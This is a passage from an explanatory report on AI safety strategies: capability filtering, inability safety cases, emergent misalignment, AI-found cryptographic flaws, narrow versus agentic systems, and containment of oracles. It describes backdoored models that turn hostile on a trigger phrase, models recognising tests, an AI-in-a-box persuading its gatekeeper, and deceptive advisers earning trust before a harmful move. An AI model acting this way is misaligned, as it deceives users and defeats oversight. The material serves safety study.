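Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones did. This eases the worry that a model may need to understand a subject to recognize which questions it should refuse, at least when it is meant to refuse the whole subject. The Scientist AI's guardrail has a harder task, because it must estimate how much harm a particular answer would cause. A predictor that knew no virology might underestimate the harm from a dangerous answer about a virus.

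### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in October 2026, is the largest model with a published comparison of this kind. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as the company's earlier K3 model with much more training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of task. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. K3.1 Pro is also trained to act, so it is an agent rather than a pure predictor.

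*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarizes Moonshot's account of the model's hacking ability. The model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as the extra training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Because the company planned to let anyone download the model, it removed both and kept ordinary programming tasks.

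Moonshot then measured how often the model could exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software within three attempts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and K3 had solved 33.3%. The extra training therefore added 57 percentage points, and the cuts removed about a sixth of that gain.

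The cuts also do little to reduce what a criminal can download, because DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model, scored 85.7% on the same test.

Few developers have published results for a frontier model with and without a set of training data, so the comparison is valuable. But it doesn't test filtering before pretraining. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on K3, which had already finished pretraining, so the new model kept whatever K3 had learned about security. The cuts removed only later text and practice tasks, which may explain part of the difference from Rathi and Radford's results on medicine.

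The overlap between hacking and ordinary programming probably explains much of the rest. To exploit a flaw, a programmer has to understand what a program does, work out how it handles unexpected input, write code and correct it when it fails. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) concludes that the strongest closed models are ahead more because they can keep a long operation coherent and adapt to setbacks than because of basic security knowledge. Ordinary programming tasks can teach these skills too. Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with driving red and blue cars fits hacking and programming much better than protein folding and persuasion.

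Government tests also suggest that much of the ability remained. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, and AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, had K3 attack a simulated company network. On average, it reached step 17 of a 32-step attack, while the best US models reached step 28.5. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the released K3.1 Pro matched a restricted Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks. No open-weight model had reached that level before.

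Maier explains that Moonshot wanted to keep open models from extending the limits of what AI can do in hacking, and that the company considers K3.1 Pro weaker than closed models that had been public for at least three months. AISI's finding that open models remain some months behind is broadly consistent with this aim. However, Moonshot did not set out to make its model harmless, and an inability argument requires the model to be too weak to cause serious harm, whatever other models can do.

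### Facts that nobody wrote down

Even a perfect filter removes only what the training text states, and a model may infer some of the missing information from the text that remains. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. Suppose the distances are about 340 kilometres to London, 880 to Berlin and 1,100 to Rome. Only Paris fits all three, although no single document identifies it. After training, the models could often name the hidden city and answer questions about it without seeing the distances again. GPT-4 did this better than GPT-3.5, but neither was reliable, particularly on more complicated problems.

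Training a predictor encourages this kind of inference, because a model that represents the city as Paris can predict every distance without memorizing each one. Bostrom had a similar worry about an AI allowed to process only facts about peptide chemistry.

Rathi and Radford later designed their filters with this risk in mind. They considered letting the model read medical words without training it to predict them. But they warned, citing Treutlein and colleagues, that the model might still learn something about those words from the surrounding text, so they also tried replacing each word with a blank marker. The factor of 7,000 comes from this stricter version. The filtered models had learned plenty of biology, but they couldn't reconstruct enough medicine from it to beat chance on the exams. This is good evidence that such gaps can persist in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, but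 a model that reasons better might fill more of them.

How much of a gap in its knowledge a model could fill by reasoning depends on the missing fact. A randomly chosen password has no connection with anything else, so reasoning cannot recover it. The result of a laboratory experiment is harder to hide, because theory may rule out most alternatives. The way to exploit a programming error largely follows from how computers work, which any good programming model has to learn. If a developer removes every description of the exploit, the model may still find it, though it has to reason for longer. A filter that is good enough for one model may therefore be inadequate for a later one that reasons better, even if both learn from the same text.

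### Making an inability argument

A developer who has removed an ability still needs to convince other people that it is gone. One way is to make a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risk is acceptable. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, describes inability as one possible basis for such an argument. A developer could instead argue that outside controls would prevent a catastrophe, or that the AI is trustworthy even though it could cause one. Arguing from inability is attractive because it requires no claim about the system's goals.

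*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how to make this argument for cyberattacks. A developer identifies the ways an attack could cause harm and derives test tasks from them. It then specifies how to test the model and uses the results to argue that the risk is acceptable.

Suppose the threat is that someone with no technical training uses a general predictor to shut down a hospital's computers. Testers could build a simulated hospital network that is easier to attack than a real one, perhaps with older software and nobody watching for intruders. If the model can't guide a beginner through an attack on the easy version, it probably can't guide one through an attack on a real network. But this reasoning fails if a real attack could take a route the testers didn't consider, such as persuading a receptionist to give out a password.

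Tests of knowledge are even less direct. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP-Bio doesn't measure whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, which may also require interpreting images and using tools. A high score therefore doesn't prove that the model could give dangerous help, though a low score may still be useful evidence that it couldn't if the threat requires the missing facts.

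A model's failure on a test is weak evidence that an ability is gone unless testers have seriously tried to bring out the most the model can do, which researchers call elicitation. Elicitation is especially difficult with pure predictors, because they may continue a beginner's question with another beginner's mistake. Testers have to find a context in which an expert is the likely author. A fine-tuned model may be easier to question, but its results can also depend on the set-up. In a safety audit, Anzen Research tested K3 in two configurations that differed in their filters and in whether the model reasoned before answering. The results differed so much that Anzen reported ranges instead of a single score.

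The margin between the model's test performance and the performance the harm would require therefore has to cover both imperfect elicitation and later improvement. As an invented example, suppose a serious attack becomes likely once a model can solve 50% of the test tasks, and the model solves 20%. If better elicitation might add 15 percentage points, and improvements before the next test another 10, the estimate rises to 45%, which leaves a margin of five points.

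A margin like this can disappear quickly. Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of Moonshot's hacking tasks, and the same underlying network solved 90.5% after further training. Some of this increase was new learning that no test of K3 could have revealed. But once a developer releases a model's weights, other people can train it further too, so the safety case has to allow for the abilities they might add.

Filtering can strengthen the case that an ability is gone. O'Brien and colleagues report that several researchers consider resistance to many kinds of tampering strong evidence that a model really lacks an ability. If a model still fails after testers have tried to teach it the missing subject, that is more convincing than if it fails when asked. But O'Brien and colleagues caution that even determined tests can only set a lower bound on how dangerous a model is, since a better attempt might reveal more.

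### What 300 failures show

Suppose testers give a model 300 chances to complete a dangerous task, and it fails every time. If its true chance of success is *p* and the tries are independent, the probability of no successes in *n* tries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*.

For 300 tries, this gives about 1%. A model that succeeded 1% of the time would succeed about 10,000 times in a million tries. The table shows how much testing it takes to rule out lower rates.

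| Tries without a success | Highest plausible success rate | Successes this would allow in a million tries |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A 1% success rate matters more when the user can recognize a success. Someone trying to break into a computer can see whether an attempt has worked, and 100 independent attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. A poisoner with 100 different recipes, only one of them correct, would have more trouble telling which one works.

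The bound also assumes that the tries are independent. If the 300 tries consist of 30 tasks repeated ten times each, and the result depends mostly on the task, they provide little more evidence than 30 tries. The highest plausible rate is then nearly 10%. The bound does not cover questions unlike those in the test, and a person looking for dangerous help can choose what to ask. Some models also show signs of recognizing when they are being tested, and such a model might behave differently in ordinary use.

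Failures at a dangerous task are more convincing if the model also fails at far easier tasks, because a hidden 1% success rate at the dangerous task is then much less likely than the calculation alone would imply. Testers can therefore learn more from a series of gradually harder tasks than from repeating one very hard task. They can also see how close the model is getting to the dangerous level.

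### How developers lost the argument

In some fields, developers can no longer make an inability argument for their strongest models. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), to Claude Opus 4. O'Brien and colleagues quote the company's explanation that it "could not rule out" that the model could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or make weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic could no longer show that Opus 4 was unable to do this, which is enough to defeat an inability argument. The company did not conclude that the model could do it.

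OpenAI took a similar precaution when it launched ChatGPT Agent in 2025 by treating the system as highly capable in biology and chemistry. The new uncertainty meant that developers now had to rely on other safeguards, though it did not prove that their systems were unsafe.

The argument about hacking failed more plainly. Anthropic had previously said that it couldn't exclude a dangerous ability. In April 2026, it restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because it believed that a leap in the model's hacking ability had made it dangerous. It offered the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. AISI describes the progress of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on long simulated attacks as among the largest jumps it has seen.

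When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public in June 2026, its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic can therefore make a limited version of the inability argument, that the weaker model couldn't provide much dangerous help. But it also has to show that the system detects the requests it should send there. If the system caught 99% of 1,000 requests for help with a serious attack, ten would still reach the stronger model.

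Routing, like the Scientist AI's guardrail, does not restrict anyone who has a copy of the model. Moonshot planned to publish its model's weights, so it had to try to change the model itself.

All of these models are fine-tuned, and Moonshot's account suggests much of Kimi's hacking skill came from training after pretraining. A pure predictor of the same size might lose track during a long attack, although scaffolding could help. But it would have read the same chemistry and biology, so the argument that it is safe because it lacks dangerous knowledge might fail about as early as it would for an agent. The best evidence that developers can prevent this comes from models hundreds of times smaller than Kimi, where researchers left the knowledge out of the pretraining data or confined it to a part of the model they could delete.

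## Whether narrow domains stay narrow, harmless and useful enough

Domain confinement limits a model to one subject, which makes it easier to be sure what the model can't do than when developers try to filter one subject out of a general model. For example, it doesn't take extensive testing to show that a protein model can't write a fraudulent email. But this confidence depends on how the developer made the model narrow. Training a model on a single subject from the start is expensive and requires a lot of data on that subject, so many companies instead tune a general model for one task.

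### What narrow tuning does to a general model

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, on about 6,000 examples in which a user asked for coding help and received code with a security flaw that the answer didn't mention. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, saying for example that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the further-trained model's rate was about 6%. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

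Training on insecure code does not always have this effect. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model learned to write the same code but showed almost no misalignment elsewhere. In another version, the model learned to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase, and it gave hostile answers only when the phrase was present. A company that didn't know the phrase could test such a model thoroughly and find nothing wrong.

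One explanation is that the examples are evidence about what kind of character the model should imitate. Suppose a model initially assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the author of the answers being malicious, and a malicious author is three times as likely as an ordinary one to hide a flaw in a piece of code. After seven flawed examples, the probability that the author is malicious is 69%, and after ten it is 98%. A malicious author would also be hostile on other topics. But if the user asks for flawed code for a class, a helpful author would supply it too, so the examples reveal little about the author's character.

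This explanation fits the control experiment well, but it predicts too strong an effect. After 6,000 examples, a model that reasoned this way would be almost certain that the author was malicious, whereas GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers to most questions. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticizes the original "malicious persona" account as vague and looks for an explanation in how similarly the model represents different kinds of text before tuning. It also describes work by Soligo and colleagues, who argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment limited to one task.

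*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found evidence that the general model's state before narrow tuning matters. The model's internal activity as it read each test question before tuning helped predict how well aligned its answer to that question would be afterwards. Tuning also shifted the model's activity in similar directions on the training examples and on the unrelated questions. The researchers tried several learning schedules but found no strong example of one that taught the narrow task equally well without the broader damage.

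### How large and how stable the effect is

The measured size of the effect depends on how researchers count misaligned answers. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a common method, in which another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence rule excludes gibberish, but the alignment threshold is fairly arbitrary. If 12 of 100 coherent answers scored below 30 for alignment and another 10 scored between 30 and 40, raising the threshold to 40 would increase the misalignment rate from 12% to 22%.

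*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that lost ability can look like changed behaviour when only a single rate is measured. A model that has become worse at medicine may give dangerous advice without any hostility. The paper therefore measures eight kinds of behaviour separately and compares each model with one tuned on similar but harmless data. Models with similar overall rates often misbehaved in different ways, and a model with a low overall rate could still show a large change in one behaviour.

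In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), researchers produced misalignment by narrow tuning, as others had, and a few good examples at first seemed to remove it almost immediately. They later traced most of this apparent cure to differences in answer length in their training data. When they evened out the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The experiment supports the finding that narrow tuning can change a model's behaviour broadly, but it gives little reason to trust any simple account of when this happens or how to reverse it.

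A hospital that tunes a general model on its own records may change how the model behaves on subjects the records never mention. Edward Turner and colleagues have produced emergent misalignment by tuning models on bad medical advice as well as bad code. The hospital should therefore test its model outside medicine too, and compare it with a copy tuned on harmless data.

A system trained on only one subject is much less prone to emergent misalignment, which requires a model that already represents malicious characters and can write in their voice. A protein model trained on thousands of wrong structures would predict wrong structures, which could be harmful, but it has no opinions about humanity to change. The finding is therefore a reason to worry about Drexler's translator, which keeps its broad knowledge, and about any narrow product made by tuning a chatbot. It has little bearing on AlphaFold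 or a model trained purely on mathematics.

The models in these experiments were mostly fine-tuned assistants rather than pure predictors. A pure predictor could show the same effect without acquiring a goal, if the new text shifted its predictions toward what a different kind of author would write.

### Mathematics that breaks codes

A system confined to one subject can still cause harm within it. Much of the internet's security depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, so a theorem-proving oracle could weaken that security by helping someone solve them. Such an oracle seemed a good candidate for a safe and powerful system because mathematics looks like one of the safest subjects.

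On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed and did not come from programming errors. The companies told the US government before publishing the statement. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods.

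An invented example shows why a purely mathematical result can matter so much. A cipher with a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and a computer trying a trillion keys a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. If someone found a shortcut that needed only 2⁶⁴ steps, the same computer would finish in about seven months. The shortcut might fit in a few pages, and anyone who read them could use it. The real weaknesses could be much smaller than this or affect little-used systems. The companies have not released enough detail for outsiders to judge.

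Official descriptions of the danger differ. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other agencies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true, because a spy can record encrypted messages now and read them once an attack becomes practical. That matters a great deal for a secret that must last 20 years, but very little for tomorrow's card payment.

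The companies' plans suggest that they take the findings seriously. Both had expected to move their systems to "post-quantum" encryption several years from now, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the US standards for this encryption rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two earlier results of this kind, both attacks that researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other improved on previous attacks against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use.

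The July attacks also show that a harmful result can be easier to check than a harmless one. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that anyone could run the code for the HAWK attack on a weaker version of the scheme and see within a few hours whether it recovered the keys. A thief could use a working attack without understanding the mathematics behind it. The improved attack on AES was too subtle to check by running it. A machine-checked proof could help, but experts would still have to confirm that the theorem stated what they thought it did.

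### What a proof-only system would change

The cryptography findings weaken the claims that a mathematical AI would be harmless and that it would be too weak to matter. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that any theorem would change the world's prospects. A theorem about cryptography still wouldn't stop a careless AI developer, but it could affect the security of banks, governments and hospitals.

A proof checker does not protect against this danger, because it establishes only whether a proof is correct. "This procedure recovers the key in 2⁶⁴ steps" can be a theorem, and checking its proof would assure an attacker that the procedure works. The danger exists even if the system deceives no one and its output is correct.

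But the findings don't show what a system that could only prove theorems would discover. Claude Mythos Preview is a general model fine-tuned to act, and the models that Anthropic and OpenAI build were trained on far more than mathematics. A general model can draw on the published literature about a cipher, write a program to test an idea, and revise the idea when the program fails. Someone would have to give a proof-only system the statement to prove, so they would already need to suspect that an attack existed and be able to describe it precisely.

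That would make an accidental discovery less likely but would not prevent a deliberate one. The researchers at both companies were testing their models' abilities in cryptography, so people had chosen the subject there too. A cryptographer could give a proof-only system a series of candidate statements and see which ones it can prove. Banning questions about ciphers might not be enough, because the proof of a harmless-looking statement about whole numbers could contain a faster way to factor them.

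The same result can also protect people. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is a good argument for looking, provided defenders can replace the affected systems before anyone else finds the weakness. The companies have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their strongest models and begun adding safeguards against requests for new attacks. Even a system that could do only mathematics would need these limits on access and use.

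### Dual use in biology and chemistry

In biology and chemistry, the overlap between helpful and harmful skills is more familiar, and Mateusz's high-risk domains include medical research for this reason.

Safety testers measure some of the same skills that drug companies pay for. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes its tests of abilities relevant to biological misuse, with OpenAI's biology filters switched off. The model scored higher than any SecureBio had tested before on three of its four knowledge benchmarks. It also excelled at protein-design workflows and at reproducing published biological AI tools. These are ordinary research tasks, and the scores don't indicate who will use the skills or for what.

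GPT-5.6 Sol is a general model, so it can explain its answers, plan a project and help with the steps between prediction and experiment. A narrow model leaves that work to the user, which stops people who lack the training but not experts. Narrowness therefore protects less against users who can do more of the work themselves, or who have a general assistant that can install and operate the narrow model.

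### AlphaFold and the general models

To replace a general system, a narrow one must also be useful enough. AlphaFold is the best evidence that a system can be both narrow and very useful. Google DeepMind (2025) says more than three million researchers in over 190 countries have used its free database of predicted protein structures, including more than a million in low- and middle-income countries. Over 30% of the research related to AlphaFold aims to better understand disease. The work earned a Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024.

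These figures come from the developer and measure use. They don't show how many patients are healthier as a result, which would be hard to estimate so soon. But they are enough to show that a system can make a large contribution to science without being general or acting on its own. A biologist can look up a structure in the database without running any AI.

By late 2026, general models could do some of this specialized work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November, reports that the company's general models designed proteins using reasoning and code, though specialized models helped supply sequences and choose which candidates to test. Laboratory tests showed evidence of binding across five targets.

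Anthropic tested a different arrangement, in which a general model operates specialized ones. It gave Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview written instructions for running a protein design project, then let them work for 24 to 48 hours with no human input into the designs. The models researched each target, chose where a protein should attach to it, and installed and ran open-source programs for designing proteins and predicting their structures. Two outside laboratories made the proteins and measured how well they bound. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound to their targets. Fifteen targets gave usable measurements, and 14 of them had at least one design that bound.

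Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) compares this with a typical rate of 10–15% in current projects. At these rates, a laboratory would have to make about four of Claude's designs, or seven to ten from a typical project, to expect one that binds. But some proteins are much harder to bind than others, so part of the gap may come from the choice of targets.

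Specialized models have kept improving too. UW Medicine's *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design* (2026) announced a new open-source model in October that surpasses its predecessors on difficult design problems. In Anthropic's experiment, much of what the general model did was the work around such programs, which Anthropic says has taken a specialist weeks or months per target. A laboratory that used only narrow systems could still design proteins by having a specialist do that work, but it would need more time and labour.

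However, speed and labour cost money, which gives laboratories a reason to let general agents run narrow models. Confining a model to a narrow domain then does little to limit the whole system, because the agent running the protein model has information about people and computers even though the protein model has none.

### Why systems that act tend to win

Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that this kind of pressure is general, and that systems that only advise will lose to systems that act, because acting makes a system more profitable and more intelligent.

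The economic argument for removing human approval starts with delay. If a person's approval takes up half the time needed for each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of the process. As the AI gets faster, the person accounts for more of the remaining delay, and removing them becomes more tempting. The person may also stop improving the decisions. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, humans at first chose most of the moves. According to Branwen, by around 2007 players were increasingly losing games through their own errors, including clicking on the wrong square.

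The argument about intelligence is that a system learns more if it can choose what to find out. Suppose a chemist wants to know the lowest dose at which a drug works, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 units, and can run only ten tests. Testing ten evenly spaced doses, fixed in advance, narrows the answer to a range of about 91 units. If the chemist instead uses each result to choose the next dose, halving the remaining range each time, ten tests narrow it to about one unit. Branwen applies the same reasoning to choosing training data, deciding how long to think about a question and using outside tools.

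A predictor can get some of these benefits without becoming an agent. For example, a few lines of ordinary code can pick the next dose in the chemist's experiment. Bengio and colleagues propose that a Scientist AI choose experiments this way. The system as a whole then acts, but people can inspect its rule for acting. Most of a model's intelligence may also continue to come from prediction on fixed data, with fairly small agents built on top.

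Branwen also argues that an agent can never do worse than a tool, since it could always choose to only answer questions. That is true of an ideal agent with enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. But Li and colleagues found that real models fine-tuned to act became worse at predicting ordinary text.

The market has largely gone the way Branwen expected. The strongest models of late 2026 are trained to act, and If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* explains that this makes business sense and users want it. But Branwen's argument is about whether an AI advises or acts, not how broad its abilities are. A self-driving car acts without a human in the loop and is still narrow, and Bounded AI allows agents inside a chosen domain. So the argument counts more directly against the Scientist AI and Karnofsky's tools than against narrow systems. Narrow systems face a separate pressure,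 because customers will often pay more for a model that can do many jobs.

### Changing what pays

Branwen concedes that regulation or fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but insists that "the pressure will always be there". Judging by aviation, rules can hold for a long time against such pressure. Autopilots have handled most of a typical flight for decades, yet regulators still require human pilots in airliners.

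Rules can also reduce the advantage of acting faster. Suppose a new drug takes two years to design and eight years to test and approve. A chemist with a narrow tool might halve the design time, bringing the total to nine years. An autonomous agent that designed the drug in a week would bring it to about eight. The agent designs the drug about 50 times faster than the chemist, but patients get it only a year sooner. In share trading, where no law requires years of trials, a similar difference in speed could decide who profits.

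Liability can make a narrow tool more profitable than an agent by making companies pay for the damage their systems cause. Suppose an agent would save a company $10 million a year and a narrow tool $6 million, but the agent has a 2% chance each year of causing $300 million of damage. If other people bear that damage, the agent is worth $4 million a year more to the company than the tool. If the company has to pay, the expected damage costs it $6 million a year, which cuts the agent's value to $4 million and makes the tool the better choice. Aguirre's proposal for strict liability, with an exemption for systems that developers can show to be safe, relies on this effect.

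The effect weakens as the possible damage grows. If the company in the example owns only $50 million, it can't pay more than that. The agent's expected cost then falls to $1 million a year, and the agent is again the more profitable choice. Requiring insurance would help with accidents of this size. For a disaster that no insurer could cover, the rule has to apply before anyone runs the system, as a licensing requirement does.

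Armed forces are a harder case, because the government that would enforce such a rule is also the customer. Branwen describes the US Air Force's struggle to hire enough people to oversee its drones, and signs that these overseers were starting to approve decisions without scrutiny.

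## Isolating a system and limiting what it can say

A developer who wants a broad system and can't show that it lacks dangerous abilities can still limit its contact with the world. An argument that a system lacks dangerous abilities is about the model, but containment depends on the whole installation, including the computer, its connections and the people who use it, so the same model can be contained well in one building and badly in another.

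Suppose a hospital runs a general predictor on a computer with no network connection. A technician loads patient records from a memory stick, and two doctors read the answers on a screen. An inspector would have to trace every route information could take in or out, including the memory stick and the company that repairs the computer. She would also ask what the doctors do with the answers, how capable the hospital assumed the system to be, and what would happen if an assumption were wrong. For example, would anyone notice a forgotten wireless card before it led to damage?

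A predictor without goals would not try to escape, but containment could still be useful because it makes the model harder to steal and harder for staff to connect to a program that acts on its answers.

### What a container has to do

*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) lists six requirements for safely testing an AI whose aims and abilities nobody fully knows. The container must block unintended channels, such as the internet, radio interference and deleted files left on a disk. It must prevent the AI from altering its own logs. It needs "tripwires", automatic checks that shut the AI down if something looks wrong, and the AI must not be able to remove or closely examine them. Researchers must be able to repeat a test and get the same result, restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards, and keep simultaneous tests from communicating.

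Several of these requirements are meant to make the test results trustworthy. If an AI could leave itself a note during Monday's test, the note might affect Tuesday's result without the researchers knowing. Disconnecting the computer from every network would not prevent this. Keeping a computer disconnected is also harder than it sounds, because developers may add a connection to get around a technical problem. Babcock and colleagues found that no software available in 2016 met all six requirements, but they thought developers could build a secure container mostly from existing techniques.

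Researchers mainly learn whether an AI is dangerous by testing it, so they have to build the container before they know how strong it must be. Babcock and colleagues therefore want the container to withstand an AI much more intelligent than expected. They recommend several layers of protection, with alarms in the outer layers so that developers can shut the AI down after it breaks through an inner one.

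Multiple barriers help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three barriers has a 5% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 8,000. But if there is also a 1% chance that somebody steals a password that opens all three, the total risk is at least 1%, or 80 times higher.

### The people who read the answers

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined how people might control and use an oracle. Even an isolated oracle can affect the world through the people who read its answers. Yudkowsky tested this in a role-playing experiment where he played an AI and tried to persuade another person to let him out. He succeeded even though the other person had a financial reason to refuse, and other people have since repeated the result. These experiments show that a person whose only job is to refuse can still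 be persuaded, but they don't show how persuasive any particular AI would be, because a human played the AI.

Babcock and colleagues conclude that the rules should depend on how intelligent the developers think the AI is. Beyond some level, nobody should hold a two-way conversation with an AI they don't trust, and beyond a higher level, people should be careful even with its log files. Developers who underestimate the AI will therefore choose rules that are too lax.

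Strict rules also make the AI less useful. Babcock and colleagues call a measure "light" if it puts little burden on developers, such as placing the off switch within reach, and "heavy" if it severely reduces the AI's performance or usefulness. One of their heavy measures is to let the AI answer only a small number of multiple-choice questions.

### Three bits at a time

Armstrong and O'Rourke, who proposed the counterfactual oracle, also proposed an oracle that can convey very little information because it has to choose each answer from a short list. With eight options, each answer carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits, since three yes-or-no questions can identify one option in eight.

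A thousand such multiple-choice answers carry 3,000 bits. At the usual eight bits per character, that is enough for 375 characters of text, or about 60 words. A single written answer of 500 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 100,000, can carry up to about 8,300 bits, nearly three times as much.

The main benefit of limiting an oracle to a fixed list of answers is that people can consider each one before they ask. Before a doctor asks which of eight approved drugs to try first, she can remove any that would be dangerous for the patient. The oracle can only pick from the list, so it can't talk her into anything or give her a computer program to run.

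This protection weakens when one question leads to another. Ten questions with eight options each have about a billion possible sequences of answers, too many for anyone to review. The inspector also has to count every signal that reaches the reader. If an oracle could choose which of 16 seconds to answer in, its timing would carry another four bits, more than the three bits in the answer itself. The hospital could prevent this by displaying every answer at a fixed time.

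How much the limit reduces the oracle's usefulness depends on how much people already know. A chemist with a list of a million molecules could find the best one in seven answers by dividing the list into eight groups, asking which group contains it, and repeating the process with that group. But to describe a new protein of 100 amino acids, each of 20 possible kinds, the oracle would need 432 bits, or about 145 answers. The chemist would then have a protein that the oracle had designed, and checking each answer separately would tell her little about what the protein does.

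Short answers don't prevent misuse either. A poisoner with the same list of molecules could find the most toxic one in seven questions.

Limiting an answer's length also doesn't make it true. Suppose one of the doctor's eight drugs would kill the patient and she hasn't noticed. An oracle that picked at random would choose that drug one time in eight, but one whose goal was to harm the patient would choose it every time. The limit prevents harm only if the doctor could safely accept the worst option on the list.

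Limiting an honest predictor's answers could also make them less informative. If it has to report a risk in one of eight equal bands, the lowest runs from 0% to 12.5%. A drug with a 0.1% chance of causing liver failure would get the same answer as one with a 10% chance. A doctor could ask for narrower bands at the low end, but she would have to know in advance that she needed more detail there.

### Chess advisers that may be lying

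People will sometimes have to decide whether to trust an answer they can't check. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2021) proposes using chess to study such decisions. A player would get advice from a much stronger program trained either to help them win or to make them lose. The player would know the chance of getting each kind of adviser, but not which one they had.

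For example, suppose a player wins 50% of games alone, 90% by always following a friendly adviser, and 5% by always following a deceptive one. If 40% of advisers are friendly and the rest are deceptive, a player who always follows the advice wins only 39% of games and would do better to ignore it. The experiment would test whether the player can beat 50% by following only some of the advice.

Miller and colleagues would first train AIs to play all the parts, then let humans take the player's place. The player would choose a move before hearing any advice, then keep it or switch to a suggested one, to show whether advice changes the player's mind. They would also vary the length of the messages and whether the player can ask questions. Oracles would look less promising if players ignored all advice whenever the chance of a friendly adviser fell below 40% than if they did so only below 20%.

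A deceptive adviser has to suggest moves that look good but turn out badly later. A friendly adviser may have to suggest a weaker move that the player will trust, because the strongest move may look strange. Distrust therefore makes even honest advice less valuable.

Miller and colleagues use a simpler game to show when an adviser can prove it is friendly. The player opens two of many doors, one at a time, and the adviser suggests a door before each choice. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest hide nothing. If friendly advisers are common enough, they suggest the door with the great prize first. A deceptive adviser would not, because it could not gain enough later to make up for giving that prize away. A player who finds the great prize can therefore trust the second suggestion.

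Now suppose one door hides a trap that works only if the player opens it second, and that does far more harm than the great prize does good. A deceptive adviser would reveal the great prize first to gain the player's trust. If a friendly adviser would also reveal it first, and the small prize is worth 3 points while the trap takes away 100, the player should expect to gain from following the second suggestion only if the adviser is more than about 97% likely to be friendly.

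The same problem could arise with an oracle that has goals. Years of good answers to minor questions would be weak evidence that it could be trusted on a question where a wrong answer could kill thousands of people. A predictor without goals would have no reason to build trust this way, although it might imitate someone who did.

The best protection against a deceptive adviser is to check its suggestions. Miller and colleagues point out that if a player can do this easily, the adviser can only waste a little of the player's time. They also warn that AI developers who learn to outwit a chess adviser might wrongly conclude that they could handle a powerful general oracle.

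### No procedure can judge every program

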